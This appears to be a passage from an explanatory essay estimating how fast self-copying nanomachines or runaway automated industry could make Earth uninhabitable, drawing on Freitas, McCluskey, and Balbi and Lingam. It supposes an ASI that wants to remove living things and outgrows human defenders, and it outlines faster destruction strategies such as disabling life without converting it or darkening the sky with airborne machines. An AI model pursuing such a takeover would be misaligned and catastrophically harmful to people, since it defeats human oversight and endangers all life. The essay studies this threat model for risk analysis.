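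Drexler still held that physics allows runaway replication. His argument about incentives applies to manufacturers, who want products, but not to anyone who wants a weapon. An ASI that wanted to remove living things might do engineering that no company would pay for.

### Two hours in theory

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast such machines could spread. He started with the fastest conceivable case, in which the machines always have food within reach and nothing gets in their way. Their total mass then grows as

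M = M₀ × e^(t/τ).

- M₀ is the mass of the first machine, about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Freitas thinks a working replicator could hardly be smaller.
- τ (tau) is the copying time, which he puts at 100 seconds or more.
- t is the time since the start, in seconds.

Freitas estimated that living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, the main material the machines would need. The first machine's mass would have to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³² to match that amount. This would take 75.6 copying times, or roughly 7,600 seconds (a little over two hours).

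The formula assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. If a copy had to be complete before it started work, the population would double every 100 seconds, and the whole process would take about three hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves, and they can digest only a few kinds of food.

The result hardly depends on how much life there is. In the census described earlier, Bar-On and colleagues found about 550 gigatonnes of carbon in living things, half of Freitas's figure. Halving the amount to convert would save the machines about 69 seconds, less than one copying time. Even if Freitas's figure were a thousand times too high, correcting it would save less than 12 minutes.

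### Distance, scarce elements and heat

Nothing grows exponentially for long in a confined space. Freitas and Merkle give the example of identical square machines that copy themselves, packed together on a flat surface. After four generations, the machines in the middle have no free sides and only those at the edge can keep copying, so growth slows sharply.

The machines would also have to travel. Freitas calculates that they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point at 10 metres per second, roughly the average wind speed. With 10,000 evenly spaced starting points, they would need six hours. People would therefore have time to respond to a laboratory accident, but little time if a system with aircraft planned the release.

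Scarce elements would slow copying too. The designs that Freitas examined contain up to 41 times as much sulphur, by weight, as living things do. If the sulphur supply limited copying, each copy could take 41 times as long, or about three and a half days instead of two hours. A designer might avoid much of this delay by using less sulphur.

Heat is the most serious obstacle. Freitas assumes that building each kilogram of machine releases about 100 megajoules, so converting all living things, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. In his simple model, an Earth 4°C warmer gives off about 10,000 terawatts more than it receives from the Sun. Shedding all the heat at that rate would take about 20 months.

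Machines that ran hotter could work faster, but the water in their food would boil if the Earth's average temperature passed 100°C. The table shows how long the last round of copying, which produces most of the heat, would take at different temperatures and levels of efficiency.

| Average temperature of the Earth | At 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C warmer in this model) | 19 months | 14 hours |
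| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The right-hand column uses a theoretical minimum from Drexler's later work. Freitas knows of no design that comes close to it, and living cells release about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Still, the comparison shows that the heat limit depends on engineering as well as physics, so an ASI that found much more efficient methods would face a much weaker limit.

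The 20 months are also less certain than the two hours, because the heat released is proportional to the mass converted. With half as much life to convert, the time falls to about ten months. By Freitas's own figures, less than a quarter of living matter would end up as machines. If only that part released 100 megajoules per kilogram, the ten months would fall to between two and three. A more realistic figure for how well the Earth radiates heat, however, makes each of these times about 40 per cent longer.

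Very slow replicators would have a different problem, since plants grow back. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

### Destroying without converting

Freitas concludes that people would notice the heat in time to mount a defence. McCluskey (2000) replied in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, an email to a discussion list, that a replicator would not need to convert everything it destroyed. It could turn a tenth of the living matter around it into new machines and disable the rest to convert later. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast for the same heat, taking two months instead of 20. He saw no reason to think this was the most dangerous strategy available.

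The heat limit applies to converting life, not to killing it. People already clear forests with fire, which takes very little energy beyond what is in the trees. Freitas describes machines floating in the air that would block sunlight without touching any living thing. They would need about 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the atmosphere, and in theory they could darken the whole sky in two days. Complete darkness would come about three and a half hours after the first 1 per cent of dimming, which today's instruments could detect. Freitas also grants that attacks meant only to destroy life are harder to stop than attacks that convert it.

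McCluskey adds that detecting a threat early doesn't guarantee that it can be stopped, citing AIDS, wildfires and military invasions. Freitas's hopes depend on defenders having machines as good as the attacker's, prepared in advance. Defenders might have them in the case of an accident or a terrorist attack. In the displacement scenario, the attacker is a system that has already outgrown its rivals, so people might be warned early and still be unable to stop it.

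### Could anyone build such machines?

Nobody has built a machine that can sustain and copy itself using resources from the natural world, let alone one that could consume everything in it. Freitas expected that building such machines would take a long, deliberate effort, and he thought they were very unlikely to arise by accident.

Some people doubt that such self-copying machines are possible. In the LessWrong discussion of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a commenter who has followed the subject since the 1990s says that research by Freitas and Ralph Merkle into building with diamond-like materials "eventually petered out" because the surfaces were so hard to work with. The commenter also cites an argument from the book *Soft Machines* that the constant jostling of molecules suits the methods of living cells better than rigid machinery. A failed research programme does not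 prove that the machines are impossible, particularly for a designer far more capable than people. But the copying time of 100 seconds describes a machine that exists only on paper, so it should not be treated as a forecast.

The post argues that none of this matters much, because ordinary self-copying robot factories could replace human industry without any exotic technology. It cites an estimate that they could double in about five weeks. Another commenter guesses that a machine shop would need around five years to copy its own contents, even excluding the electronics and other parts it cannot make. The figures describe different things, but the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about how fast large machines could copy themselves.

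### Heat from ordinary industry

Factories could also make the Earth uninhabitable through the heat they release. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface, this comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so the direct heat is negligible today.

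It would not stay negligible if energy use doubled every year, as some models of automated industry suggest it could. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with the equation

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/A)^¼ − 1],

where T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature, 288 degrees above absolute zero. Q is the heat from industry, and A is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 120,000 terawatts. The power of ¼ appears because a warm surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Starting from 20 terawatts, the equation gives these results:

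| Doublings | Heat from industry (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 6°C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11°C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 40°C |
| 13 | 163,840 | 135% | 69°C |

Industry's heat therefore reaches 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight after about six doublings and exceeds absorbed sunlight during the thirteenth. The warming becomes dangerous only after more than half of these doublings, and the next few make the planet uninhabitable.

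Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels for warming from other research. A rapid rise of about 6°C might collapse the world's biodiversity. With a rise of 12°C, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With a rise of about 42°C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the Earth would begin to lose its oceans.

Their equation is crude because it leaves out changes that the heating itself would cause in the atmosphere, so they expect the true warming to be greater. It gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, but the oceans would delay this. By Freitas's figure for their heat capacity, a year at 10,000 terawatts would warm them by only about 0.05°C if the heat were evenly mixed. Land and surface water would warm much sooner than the deep ocean. With energy use doubling every year, industry could therefore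 pass a dangerous level well before thermometers showed how much warming would follow.

The growth rate matters far more than any detail of the climate. At 2 per cent a year, close to the average since 1800, nine doublings take about 315 years. Balbi and Lingam consider only growth of 1 to 3 per cent a year and find that a planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years. With yearly doubling, the same nine doublings take nine years, although an automated economy would probably need several years to reach that rate.

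### What could keep the heat down

The calculation depends on three assumptions, each of which could be wrong: energy use keeps doubling, industry releases all its heat on Earth, and this heat adds to the heat from sunlight, as heat from nuclear power does.

**Solar power.** A solar panel collects energy that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. It adds heat only because it is darker than the ground it covers. A perfectly black panel that turned all its sunlight into useful energy would add about 30 per cent as much heat as a nuclear source supplying the same energy. Real panels waste most of the sunlight they absorb, so they need more area and add more heat for the same energy. If black panels turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, supplying 10,000 terawatts would take about 30 per cent of the Earth's surface, roughly the area of all its land. The panels would add about 15,000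 terawatts of heat, enough for about 9°C of warming by the equation above. On land, panels on that scale would also block the light from most plants.

Engineers could instead shade the Earth with reflective particles in the air or with screens in space. To cancel the heat after nine doublings, they would have to block about 8 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. By the thirteenth doubling, even blocking all of that sunlight would not cancel the heat.

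Industry in space could release its heat far from any living thing. Balbi and Lingam consider this the main way to keep growing without ruining a planet. But if industry doubled every year, its builders would have less than a decade to move most of it off the Earth, and each year of delay would double the amount they had to move.

The simplest remedy is for whoever controls the industry to stop expanding it on Earth after seven or eight doublings, when it would already be more than a hundred times its present size. This would be harder for competing systems than for a single one, because each would gain from its own growth while its heat affected everyone. Together they could ruin the planet as a side effect.

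Neither route would easily kill everything. Freitas notes that bacteria may make up nearly half of all living matter and that some live in rock as far as 3 kilometres down. He doesn't expect replicators to spread that deep, because natural radioactivity in rock supplies hundreds of billions of times less power than they would need. Some of these bacteria might survive even the loss of the oceans, but humans and other large animals would be in danger after nine or ten doublings.
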